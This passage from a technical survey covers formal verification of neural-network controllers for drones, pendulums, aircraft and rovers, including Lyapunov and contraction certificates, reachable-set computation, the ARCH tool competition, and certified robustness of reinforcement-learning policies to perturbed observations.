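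The two groups' pendulum results aren't directly comparable. Wei and colleagues use a motor that can produce one and a half times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, and their external torque is less than 1% of the motor's limit, compared with 10% for Junnarkar and colleagues.

The quadrotor certificate is weak in several respects. The drone may start at most 40 cm to the side of its target and tilted by at most 17°, and V may rise inside a ball of radius 0.12, in metres, radians and their rates combined. The wind limit of 0.003 m/s² is a force of only 0.006 newtons on this 2 kg drone, far below the force of ordinary wind. The proof also requires V to fall by only a millionth of the state's size per second. At that rate, a drop of 0.01 in V could take almost a day at the edge of the ball, although the simulated drone settled in about two seconds. The algorithm can also report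 success once it knows the minimum of the checked function to within 10^−6, even if that minimum may be slightly below zero.

The amount of computation grows because the verifier has to split the region into more boxes. If it uses only a bound on a function's slope, the error in its bounds on the function's values is proportional to the width of the box. Making those bounds ten times as accurate requires boxes a tenth as wide, which in eight dimensions means 100 million times as many. Wei and colleagues build V from networks whose slope and curvature they can bound in advance. When the verifier uses the slope at the centre of each box and a bound on the curvature, the error is proportional to the square of the width, so the same gain in accuracy requires only 10,000 times as many boxes.

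These figures are worst cases for smooth functions. The decrease condition has kinks because the policy's output stops at the motor limits, so Wei and colleagues derive a separate bound for it using the same idea. On the cart-pole, the decrease check took 13 seconds with the extra information and was unfinished after four hours without it. On the two-state pendulum, however, the simpler bounds were faster.

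More complicated V networks helped little. Increasing the cart-pole's V from two layers to four raised the certified share from 5.36% to 5.43% and lengthened the check from 13 seconds to 78.

Wei and colleagues also ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the same decrease conditions. It took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum, compared with 0.7 seconds for their own method. On four of the other systems it returned invalid numbers, and on the robot arm it stopped with an error. A setup tailored to these problems might have done better, but the comparison suggests that a general-purpose verifier doesn't yet handle every decrease condition without that tailoring.

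The disturbance in these proofs can also represent model errors, as the error block does in the cart-pole study. Wei and colleagues point out that the guarantee is then only as strong as the evidence for ε.

### Why some loops stay hard

Better software probably can't remove the growth in computation for every system. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that it is NP-hard to decide whether the closed loop settles at its target in still air, even if the network has a single neuron. NP-hard means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

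Because the loop contains only one neuron, the difficulty must come from the plant, so a small network does not guarantee an easy proof. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular drone may be much easier to verify. The result also does not rule out fast methods that sometimes return no answer, as most verifiers do.

Sum-of-squares methods are one such compromise. They search for a polynomial V, whereas the branch-and-bound check needs a finished V to work on. To show that a polynomial is never negative, it is enough to write it as a sum of squares. For example,

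x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y².

Finding a sum-of-squares form is a semidefinite program, the same kind of optimisation that quadratic constraints lead to. The search can miss a valid V because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

A ReLU neuron fits into this framework without any approximation. Its output y for an input v is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y · (y − v) = 0.

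If the plant's equations are polynomials, the whole loop has an exact description, which is an advantage over the approximate one from quadratic constraints. Tanh has no exact polynomial description, so Detailleur and colleagues propose a similarly shaped function that does. However, each neuron adds variables to the optimisation problem, and the problem's size grows quickly with the number of variables.

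The same group applied the approach to a real two-wheeled self-balancing robot, 14 cm high and modeled with four states, in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025). They trained a network to imitate a predictive controller that was too slow for the robot's small computer. They then proved that the closed loop settles at its target from a region of starting states. The network balanced the real robot better than a standard linear controller did.

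Both sum-of-squares certificates concern convergence to a point, so they don't cover persistent disturbances. The predictive controller that the network imitates accounts for disturbances, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the network. The model of the robot also omits the play in the gears.

### Contraction

A Lyapunov function measures progress towards one target. A drone that follows a moving path has no fixed target, and a separate V for every possible path would be impractical. Contraction compares two runs of the same loop with each other. If the distance between any two runs shrinks at a rate c,

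distance(t) ≤ e^(−c·t) · distance(0),

then a drone that starts beside the planned path converges to it, because the planned flight is itself one of the runs.

A plant with one state is contracting if its rate of change, as a function of the state, slopes downwards everywhere. The gap between any two runs then always shrinks. With several states, the slope becomes a matrix, and the distance between runs needs weights that may vary with the state, for much the same reason that V had to combine position and speed. Li and colleagues check contraction by searching over one state and the offset to a second, which doubles the number of dimensions.

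In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train one network as the policy for a ten-state quadrotor and another to supply the weights. Bound propagation gives lower and upper limits for each of the 100 entries of a ten-by-ten matrix. Trying every combination of these limits would mean checking about 10^30 matrices, but an older theorem shows that 1,024 (2^10) are enough to find the worst case. Although this number doubles with each additional state, 1,024 matrices are few enough to check at every training step.

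Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region spans 20 metres in each direction, speeds of up to 5 m/s and tilts of up to 22.5°. To follow a path, the drone computes the policy's commands for its actual and planned states and adds the difference to the planned command. The distance between the two states is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of 0.1 per second, so it halves about every seven seconds.

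Harapanahalli and colleagues don't prove that the drone stays in the region, and some of their simulated flights left it and later came back. The tracking guarantee holds only if a whole tube around the planned path fits inside the region, whose narrowest dimension is the tilt, at 0.39 radians on either side. The learned weights can stretch distances by a factor of up to √50, or about 7. For a hovering drone, the simplest version of the condition therefore covers starting errors of up to 0.39/7, or about 0.056, which is less than 6 cm if only the position is off. A more exact calculation might allow larger errors, but it would require finding shortest paths under the learned distance. The proof also leaves out limits on the motors.

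The quadrotor's equations contain no disturbance, so the certificate doesn't cover wind, but a standard argument can extend it. Wind that causes an acceleration of w̄ increases the weighted distance by at most 7 · w̄ per second, while contraction removes a tenth of that distance per second. The two balance at a distance of about 70 · w̄. For the hovering drone to stay inside a tube of radius 0.39, w̄ can be at most about 0.0055 m/s². This is close to the quadrotor limit of Wei and colleagues, although the two methods have little in common. Here the limit is low because the guaranteed contraction rate is slow and the stretching factor is large, so a real drone under the same policy may well tolerate much stronger wind.

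## Computing every state the system can reach

The wind limits above are low partly because the analysis summarizes the drone's whole motion with one function and one rate. A computer can instead follow the motion step by step for all allowed starting states and disturbances at once. The states that the closed loop can be in at a given time form its reachable set. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines the reachable set for a disturbance that can take any value in a given set at every moment, so the definition covers persistent perturbations.

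Computers can rarely find this set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set never touches the wall, no allowed flight hits the wall, but the drone may still be safe even if the larger set does touch it.

### One step at a time

The computation repeats four steps:

1. Bound the policy's actions over the current set of states.
2. Push the set through the plant's equations with those actions.
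3. Enlarge the result by everything the disturbance can add in one step.
4. Start again from the enlarged set.

A simple example is the unstable plant x[t+1] = 1.1 · x + u + w with the policy u = −0.6 · x + r, where the remainder r is at most 0.05 in magnitude and the push w is at most 0.3. The drone starts between 0.8 and 1. Each step halves x and then shifts it by at most 0.35 in either direction, so the next state lies between 0.05 and 0.85. The next two intervals run from −0.33 to 0.78 and from −0.51 to 0.74, and later ones approach the range from −0.7 to 0.7.

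This calculation keeps the link between the state and the action. If it used only plain limits on the action, the interval after two steps would run from −1.01 to 1.46, which extends beyond the range where the limit on r holds. Li and colleagues keep much of the link by treating the policy and the plant as one function, bounding it over a box, and feeding the result into the next step.

A real drone also moves between control steps and could touch a wall during that time. Many tools therefore compute a set that covers every state the drone can reach during each short time interval.

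Random simulation is a poor substitute for computing every reachable state. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulate a system that switches between four modes under a disturbance of up to 0.25, and only 6 of 5,000 random runs reach one of the modes. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

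### Guarantees that end

Computing the reachable sets over five seconds gives a guarantee for those five seconds only. The guarantee extends to all later times only if the set at some later time fits inside an earlier one, because the state then stays within the sets already computed. The invariant box from −1 to 1, found earlier for this plant, meets this condition.

A finite-time guarantee is often enough for a landing or a docking manoeuvre. It can also cover goals that an invariant set can't, such as reaching a certain height within five seconds. Chen and Sankaranarayanan add that parameters may drift over time, so the model is not valid forever.

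### How the excess compounds

Suppose a system has two state variables, and each step rotates its state by 45° about the target. Rotation is common in control. For example, a drone that swings about its target traces a loop in the plane of position and velocity. If the starting set is an upright square, it stands on its corner after one step, and the smallest upright square around it is √2 times as wide. The computer then rotates that larger square and encloses it again, so the width grows by the same factor at every step. The computed set is 32 times too wide after ten steps and 1,024 times too wide after twenty, although the true set has not grown.

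This is the wrapping effect, and it can make a stable loop look unstable. If each step also shrinks distances by 20%, the true set is about 1% of its original width after twenty steps. The computed square grows by a factor of 0.8 · 1.41 = 1.13 per step and ends up twelve times its original width.

In a linear loop, the computer can avoid wrapping by combining the twenty steps into a single map and enclosing the result once. Each push then contributes its own term, and the width of the reachable set from rest is the sum of the impulse response up to that step. For the overcorrecting drone this gives ±10 · (1 − 0.9^t), exactly the range of the worst sequences found earlier. This shortcut does not work with a neural network in the loop, because the network's response changes from state to state.

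### Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting

Better shapes reduce wrapping. A zonotope is a centre c plus any combination of fixed vectors, called generators, with weights between −1 and 1:

c + α₁ · g₁ + α₂ · g₂ + … + α_p · g_p.

An upright square has two generators, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The computer can rotate the square exactly by rotating these generators. It can also add a box of disturbances exactly, by appending the box's generators to the square's.

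However, the list of generators grows. If each step adds two, the square has 202 after a hundred steps. The list grows much faster when the model is uncertain. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026), the possible models form a set with κ generators. Multiplying that set by a zonotope with n generators produces n + κ + κ · n generators. With κ = 10 and n starting at 10, the zonotope has 120 after one step and 1,330 after two. The method therefore shortens the list after every step by enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one, which brings back some of the excess.

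A zonotope is always convex, and nonlinear motion bends sets into shapes that are not. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of the weights, so they can follow the bend. A Taylor model describes each state by a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error. For instance, if a tilt of up to 0.4 radians is written as 0.4 · a, with a between −1 and 1, its sine is

0.4 · a − 0.0107 · a³, give or take 0.0001.

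Every quantity is a function of the same a, so terms can cancel. In the loop above, 1.1 · a − 0.6 · a becomes 0.5 · a, and the computer doesn't have to treat the two terms as independent.

The difficulty is the number of terms. A general polynomial of degree 3 in twelve variables has 455 terms, and one of degree 5 has 6,188. A persistent disturbance adds to the difficulty because the tool must either introduce new variables at every step or put the disturbance into the error interval, where wrapping starts again.

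Splitting the set of starting states is the simplest remedy. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) describes splitting zonotopes as a common way to reduce wrapping. It helps most with nonlinear plants. A tool can replace such a plant with a linear one near the middle of the set and add a bound on the error, which grows roughly with the square of the set's width. Suppose this gives

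h[t+1] = 0.9 · h[t] + 0.2 · h[t]²

for half the width h. From h = 0.4 the set shrinks. From h = 0.6 it grows slowly, stays below 1 for twelve steps and then passes 600 at the 23rd. Engineers call this a set explosion. Cutting the starting set in two prevents it, because each half starts at 0.3.

A persistent disturbance limits what this can achieve. If it adds more than 0.0125 to h at every step, the right-hand side exceeds h for every h, so h grows without limit even from a single starting point. The tool would then have to keep splitting during the flight, and each split would multiply the number of pieces.

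Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set methods have handled linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but nonlinear ones with only tens.

### A game between controller and disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability determines, for each state, whether the controller could keep the system safe from there against the worst disturbance, rather than carrying a set forward. Let l(x) be the signed distance from x to the failure set, negative inside it. The value function V(x) is the smallest value of l during a flight that starts at x, when the controller acts to make that value as large as possible and the disturbance acts to make it as small as possible. The controller can avoid failure from x if V(x) is positive, and the disturbance can force a failure if V(x) is zero or less.

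The computation runs backwards from the end of the flight, where V equals l. Each earlier step applies

V(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over w of V_next ),

where V_next is the value at the state that follows. Take the plant x[t+1] = 1.1 · x + u + w once more, with commands of up to 0.6, pushes of up to 0.5 and a safe range from −2 to 2. At x = 1.95 the drone is still 0.05 inside the range. The best command and the worst push then take it to 2.045, so V is −0.045. V reaches zero at x = 1.91, the first limit that the removal procedure for invariant sets produced.

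In continuous time, this rule becomes a partial differential equation. The two players compete over the rate at which V changes along the motion,

H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w),

and the command that achieves the maximum is the best safety controller. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the safe set, and no wrapping occurs because V is a function on a fixed grid.

The grid also makes the method impractical for systems with many state variables. With 101 points along each axis, three state variables need about a million points. Six need about a trillion, or 4 terabytes for one copy of V, and twelve need about 10^24. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) states more generally that the computation required by Hamilton-Jacobi methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas that of many set methods grows only polynomially. Grid values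 are also approximate, so a small positive V near the boundary is weak evidence unless someone bounds the numerical error.

### Policies that misjudge the state

The standard game assumes that the controller knows the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) drops this assumption for trained policies. Because the policy is fixed, the maximum over u disappears. The only player is an adversary that, like the trained attackers described earlier, can falsify the policy's input. At every moment it picks the disturbance and the error in the state estimate, each up to a fixed size.

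For a simple policy, a formula gives the worst error. For a neural network, alpha-beta-CROWN computes at each grid point the range of commands that the allowed errors could cause, and the adversary may pick any command in that range. This is safe but pessimistic, because it includes combinations of commands and errors that may never occur.

Their first test is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a two-parameter formula turns the estimates into a turning rate. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The system has three states, and computing each value function on a grid of 101 points per axis took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

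Lin, Pinto and Bansal measured the errors on simulated runway images and set bounds to cover a given share of them. An aircraft that starts on the centreline is provably safe with bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% the original formula fails, but the method found other parameter values that keep the aircraft safe. It also showed that bad values make the policy either react too strongly to the aircraft's offset and overcorrect after a false reading, or rely too much on its heading and let it drift off the runway while the estimates show it aligned.

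The 99.68% is the share of observed errors that lie within the bounds, not the probability that the system is safe. About one observed error in 300 lies outside them. If errors were independent and the camera took ten images a second, such an error would occur about every half minute. A single one may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover it.

The second test uses a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s in the dark. Until it switches on its headlights, its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Lin, Pinto and Bansal compared a predictive controller with a network trained to imitate it. Computing the network's command ranges took about half an hour, and computing the value function took another 20 seconds. The set of unsafe starts was larger for the network, partly because it imitates the controller imperfectly and partly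 because the computed ranges are loose. For the predictive controller, 10,000 random simulations from every grid point missed many of the unsafe starts the method identified. The rover can also use the results to determine how long it can safely drive before it needs its lights.

A third experiment measures how much set propagation overestimates the unsafe set. The rover approaches a round obstacle, with position errors of up to 0.5 metres and heading errors of up to 0.1 radians. For the same network, NNV 2.0, a widely used set-based tool, computed an unsafe set with 1.86 times the volume of the Hamilton-Jacobi one for a half-second horizon and 3.17 times for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on one graphics processor.

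Lin, Pinto and Bansal attribute the gap to wrapping, since NNV enclosed its sets in a box at every step. Boxes explain only part of the gap, because removing them lowered the ratio at one second only from 2.38 to 2.04. Removing them also made longer horizons intractable, because the number of sets multiplied. The comparison also suits the grid method, since the rover has only three states. Neither the aircraft model nor the rover model includes wind or any other outside force.

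### A glider that rides the wind

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, attempted to verify a harder system, a drone a few centimetres across based on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Swarms of these gliders could drift on the wind and measure weather or pollution. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its model has six states (two velocities, pitch, pitch rate and two position coordinates), and the aerodynamic forces have many nonlinear terms.

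The policy is tiny, with hidden layers of six, four and one neurons. Kessler and colleagues trained it to imitate a conventional controller that follows a straight line downwards and issues a new command every half second. Ideally, they would have proved that from any start the drone eventually comes close to the line and stays there. No available tool could verify that property, so they split it into parts.

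Kessler and colleagues checked the policy without a model of the drone's physics, using Vehicle, a language for stating properties of networks, and Marabou, the verifier it relies on. One property is that whenever the drone is more than a distance y* above the line, the network commands it to pitch down. They could prove this only for y* of at least 46 with ordinary training, and at least 27 with the best of three other training methods. For the matching property below the line, the distance had to be at least 42 for every network. The horizontal positions in the data run from about 0.5 to 42, so they call regions this wide useless in practice. A third property, that the network gives moderate commands when the drone is near the line at a moderate pitch, failed for every width they tried.

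The tool CORA enclosed the closed loop's reachable states in zonotopes. The drone had to be within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for a network trained on worst-case input errors, but not for the ordinarily trained network. Kessler and colleagues caution that the first network may simply have learned the task better.

The proof covers a single range of starting heights, from 1.43 to 4.29, with the other five states fixed. When any of those five was also given a range, the computed set of reachable states grew uncontrollably. Even for this one range of heights, the team had to simplify the formula for the angle at which air meets the wing, split the range of starting heights and use time steps of 0.01 seconds. Some runs took more than eight hours.

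The verified model did not include wind. Its equations contain gravity and the forces of still air, and Kessler and colleagues describe the system as "two-dimensional, non-turbulent". The omission is serious for a drone designed to travel on the wind. Unless the policy corrected for it, a steady horizontal breeze of one unit per second, the drone's initial speed, would carry the drone 20 units in 20 seconds, which is ten times the permitted distance from the line.

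### The ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly competition for such tools. Its category for neural network controllers had the same twelve benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on the same hardware: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. CROWN-Reach combines the bound propagation of alpha-beta-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

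| Benchmark | States | Disturbance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | Acceleration error up to 0.0001 | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved for a constant error, 7 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | None | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | None | Proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Not proved | No result |
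| Spacecraft docking | 4 | None | Not proved | No result | Not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | None | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Not proved |
| Airplane | 12 | None | Disproved, 7 s | Disproved, 6 s | Disproved, 2 s |

The unicycle, a simple model of a car, is the only benchmark with an explicit bounded disturbance, and it is a very small one. Over the ten seconds of the test, the disturbance can change the car's speed by at most 0.001 if nothing corrects it, while the target region allows speeds of up to 0.3 in either direction. JuliaReach also assumes that the disturbance stays constant, which excludes the changes of direction that do the most harm in some control loops. There is no Immrax result for the unicycle. Immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, and a pendulum controller that the other three tools proved safe fails under that assumption.

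In another benchmark, VerticalCAS, the pilot's choice of acceleration is effectively a disturbance. The benchmark's networks advise the pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot can usually choose among three accelerations each second, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds whatever the pilot chooses. None of the tools checked every sequence of choices. They assumed either that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or that the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest at each step.

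For three of the four starting descent rates, these runs include a violation, which disproves the property at those rates. At the slowest rate, 19.5 feet per second, both fixed behaviours are safe. This doesn't prove the property at that rate, because the choice that looks worst at one step also affects later advice and so may not be part of the worst sequence.

The quadrotor must be at a height of about one metre after five seconds. It starts level, with a position up to 0.4 metres from the origin and a velocity up to 0.4 m/s along each axis. CROWN-Reach split these starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only from a region a hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions. The equations contain no wind, so the 33 seconds CORA took don't indicate how long a proof with gusts would take.

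The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The docking spacecraft has only four states and linear equations, but every tool that reported a result failed on it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety condition, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. They suggest that the cart-pole is hard because its policy acts fifty times a second, so the excess builds up over more steps.

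Training can matter more than the choice of tool. The navigation benchmark has two networks, one trained on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2.3 seconds and the point-trained one in 412 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it instead of 640.

The list of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, and no network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues propose larger networks, richer plant dynamics and harder specifications for future editions.

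## Guarantees on reward and on the probability of failure

Reachable sets and Lyapunov functions require equations for the plant, but developers who use reinforcement learning often have only a simulator or a machine that they can run. Most certificates for their policies therefore bound how much a false measurement can worsen a decision or lower the reward, or how often the system fails, rather than where the state can go.

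### Choosing the action with the best worst case

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) is an early attempt at a guarantee on reward. It uses a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each available action, and assumes that each sensor reading may be wrong by up to a set amount. It uses bound propagation to compute the lowest estimate each action could have over all the true states that fit the reading. The policy then takes the action whose lowest estimate is highest, whereas an ordinary policy takes the action with the highest estimate for the reading itself.

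Suppose a robot is approaching a pedestrian. Its network assigns a value of 0.9 to going straight, but that value drops by 2 for every metre the pedestrian is closer than measured. Swerving has a value of 0.8, which drops by 0.5 per metre. If the measurement can be wrong by 5 cm, the lowest possible values are 0.8 for going straight and 0.775 for swerving, so the robot goes straight. If it can be wrong by 10 cm, they are 0.7 and 0.75, so the robot swerves.

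In simulated encounters with pedestrians, this rule reduced collisions under both random and adversarial errors. But when the allowance for error exceeded about 0.1, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the network had been trained on too few of the states it now had to evaluate. In a cart-pole test, random errors of up to 0.25 in every reading cut the reward from 199 to 141, and the rule raised it to 180. The best allowance in that test was only 0.05, so the certificate did not cover most of the errors.

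The certificate bounds the network's estimate of the reward, which may be wrong. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has found the true values. Even the true values are correct only if readings are accurate from the next step onwards, so they leave out the later harm from a persistent perturbation. A follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a certificate for the quality of the chosen action, also based on bounds on the network's estimates.

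### Adding noise to every observation

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward itself, without analysing the network or the plant. They add random noise n to every observation before the policy receives it:

u[t] = π( y[t] + w[t] + n[t] ).

Here w is the attacker's change, and each component of n is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

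The noise helps because it partly hides the attack. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 10 cm and the attacker shifts one position reading by 5 cm. The bell curves for the noisy reading with and without the attack overlap by 80%, so the attack can't change the probability of any outcome by more than 20 percentage points, whatever the policy and the plant do with that reading.

The theorem is more precise. Let p be the probability of success without an attack, where success can be any outcome of the run, such as a total reward above 150. Let B be the attacker's budget, the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the run. Under attack, the probability of success is still at least

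Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. With p = 0.95 and B/σ = 0.5, this gives 0.87.

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes a similar guarantee for image classifiers. The proof of that guarantee relies on the attacker choosing the change before the program draws the noise, so that the noisy inputs still follow a bell curve with a shifted centre. In a control loop, the drone's first action reveals something about the noise in the first reading, and the attacker can use that to choose the second change, for instance by pushing further in the same direction as the noise. The two noisy readings together then no longer follow a shifted bell curve, so the classifier proof fails.

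Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by working backwards from the last step. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, the most harm a change can do depends only on its size, so they can merge the last two changes into one of the same combined size without reducing the worst possible harm. Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first step, where the attacker has not yet seen any noise and the classifier formula applies again. The theorem shows that no attack on any system can do more harm than a first-step attack on the worst possible system. On a particular drone, a later attack may well do more harm than one on the first reading. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game that reaches the limit exactly, so improving the formula requires facts about the plant or the policy.

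To certify an average reward, they run the noisy policy 10,000 times without an attacker. They estimate how often the reward exceeds each level, lower each of these probabilities with the formula, and combine them into a guaranteed average that holds with 95% confidence. On the cart-pole and a one-round version of Pong, this guaranteed average was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under attack. The cart-pole certificate also limits how often the pole falls early, because the reward is one point for every step the pole stays up, but few other rewards are so closely tied to failure.

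The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, in which the first player to score 21 goals wins. B limits the total energy of the attack, so the theorem covers a persistent perturbation only for a limited time. If the attacker can change every reading by a tenth of σ, the B needed to cover the attack grows with the square root of the number of steps. The table assumes that the policy succeeds 95% of the time without an attack, however long the run is.

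| Steps under attack | B/σ | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% |
| 400 | 2 | 36% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.04% |

At 100 readings a second, 2,500 steps last 25 seconds. Stronger noise raises the guarantee for a given p but makes the drone harder to fly, which lowers p.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes a limit ε on the attacker's change at each step. One of its certificates treats all the noise in a run as a single long input, so the guarantee weakens as runs get longer. If ε is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the median reward under attack is guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack for a 100-step run, but only the 2nd percentile for a 400-step run. The proof assumes that the attacker's changes are fixed in advance, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same figures for an attacker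 who adapts during the run.

Another CROP certificate avoids the growing budget. The policy averages the Q-network's estimates over many noisy copies of each observation and takes the action with the highest average. The gap between the two highest averages determines a radius within which no change to the observation alters the action. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.26σ. Where ε exceeds the radius, a program lists every action the attacker could cause, follows each one to the end of the run, and reports the lowest total reward.

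This search covers adaptive attackers because it includes every action they could provoke. It requires a deterministic plant that the program can rerun from any state, so it can't handle random gusts. The number of runs also grows quickly, reaching about a million if the attacker can choose between two actions at each of twenty steps. In the game Freeway, the guaranteed reward matched the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of attack sizes. In Pong, the search could guarantee a nonzero reward only against small attacks.

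### Certificates for cautious objectives

An average hides rare disasters. Suppose one policy always earns 8, while another earns 10 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 9. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, certify a score that penalises such variation:

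(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · total reward) ], with β < 0.

With β = −0.5, the steady policy still scores 8, but the other scores only 4.5.

The attacker's budget again applies to the whole run. It limits (sum of |w|^k)^(1/k) to at most B, where the sum covers every component of every change and k can be any finite number from 1 upwards. The paper excludes infinite k, which corresponds to a persistent perturbation limited only at each step.

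The proof follows *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which certifies the ordinary average. It replaces the attacker with a larger set of possibilities, namely every probability distribution over runs that lies within a distance B′ of the distribution without an attack. Let R = exp(β · total reward). The main theorem states that the lowest value of −E[R] over this set equals

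max over ξ > 0 and η of ξ · ( η − E[ φ*( η + B′ + R/ξ ) ] ),

where φ* is a function that depends on how one measures the distance. The expectation on the right involves only runs without an attack, so a computer can estimate it by sampling. Only two unknown numbers remain, and the problem is convex. Li, Panda and Xiang add a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

To relate B′ to B, they assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for their own attack budget. Their theorem could probably justify the assumption for k = 1 and k = 2, the two cases in the experiments, because an attack within either budget is also within Kumar and colleagues' budget. For larger k, the assumption remains unproven.

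The experiments use Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing (σ = 0.05), the cart-pole (σ = 0.2), and a machine that wears out (σ = 0.5). Cautious training generally raised the certified score, especially for large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the score rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then dropped at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from the machine problem, where a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a somewhat wrong reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision, but an overcautious policy wastes money on repairs.

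The paper plots certified scores in Lunar Lander for budgets of up to 1, but its own formula implies that most of these budgets are too large for the noise level. For k = 1, the attack could move a share B′ = 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1 of the probability from good runs to bad ones. With σ = 0.05, this share is 68% at B = 0.1 and 95% at B = 0.2, so for larger budgets the certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest possible score.

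### Supermartingales

If the plant's equations and the probability distribution of the disturbance are known, a proof can limit the probability of failure directly. It uses a function V of the state, as a Lyapunov proof does, but V has to decrease only on average. An unlucky gust may raise it. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, call their version a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that the system reaches a target region before any unsafe state with probability at least p, V must meet four conditions:

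1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at each step.

For p = 0.9, V has to grow from 1 to 10 before the system can fail. A classical inequality limits the chance of this:

P( V ever reaches λ ) ≤ V(x[0]) / λ.

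The same rule applies to a gambler's money. Someone who starts with one coin, can't borrow and plays only games that lose money on average has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding ten coins. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at ten would end up with more than one coin on average, which is impossible in losing games. The fixed decrease in the fourth condition ensures that the system eventually reaches either the target or an unsafe state.

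Suppose a drone's position x follows x[t+1] = 0.5 · x[t] + w[t], where the pushes w[t] are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The drone starts within 1 of the origin, the target is the region within 0.2, and a wall is 4 away from the origin. With V = x², the expected next value of V is 0.25 · x² + 0.01, which is at least 0.02 below x² everywhere outside the target. V is at most 1 at the start and 16 at the wall, so the probability that the drone hits the wall before reaching the target is at most 1/16 (about 6%). V = x⁴ also meets the conditions and lowers this bound to 1/256 (about 0.4%). The true probability is far smaller, since a drone at 1 would need a push of 35 standard deviations to hit the wall in one step.

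The guarantee here holds only until the drone reaches the target. Normal noise is unbounded, so if it acted forever, some push would eventually carry the drone into the wall, and no proof could give a useful guarantee for all time. For bounded noise, Žikelić and colleagues can also remove the requirement to reach a target and limit the probability of ever failing.

Their algorithm trains V and the policy together as neural networks. A verifier checks the fourth condition on a grid of states, with a small margin that covers the states in between, and returns any counterexamples for further training. Each run had a three-hour time limit.

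| Task | Verified probability of success | With an earlier kind of supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
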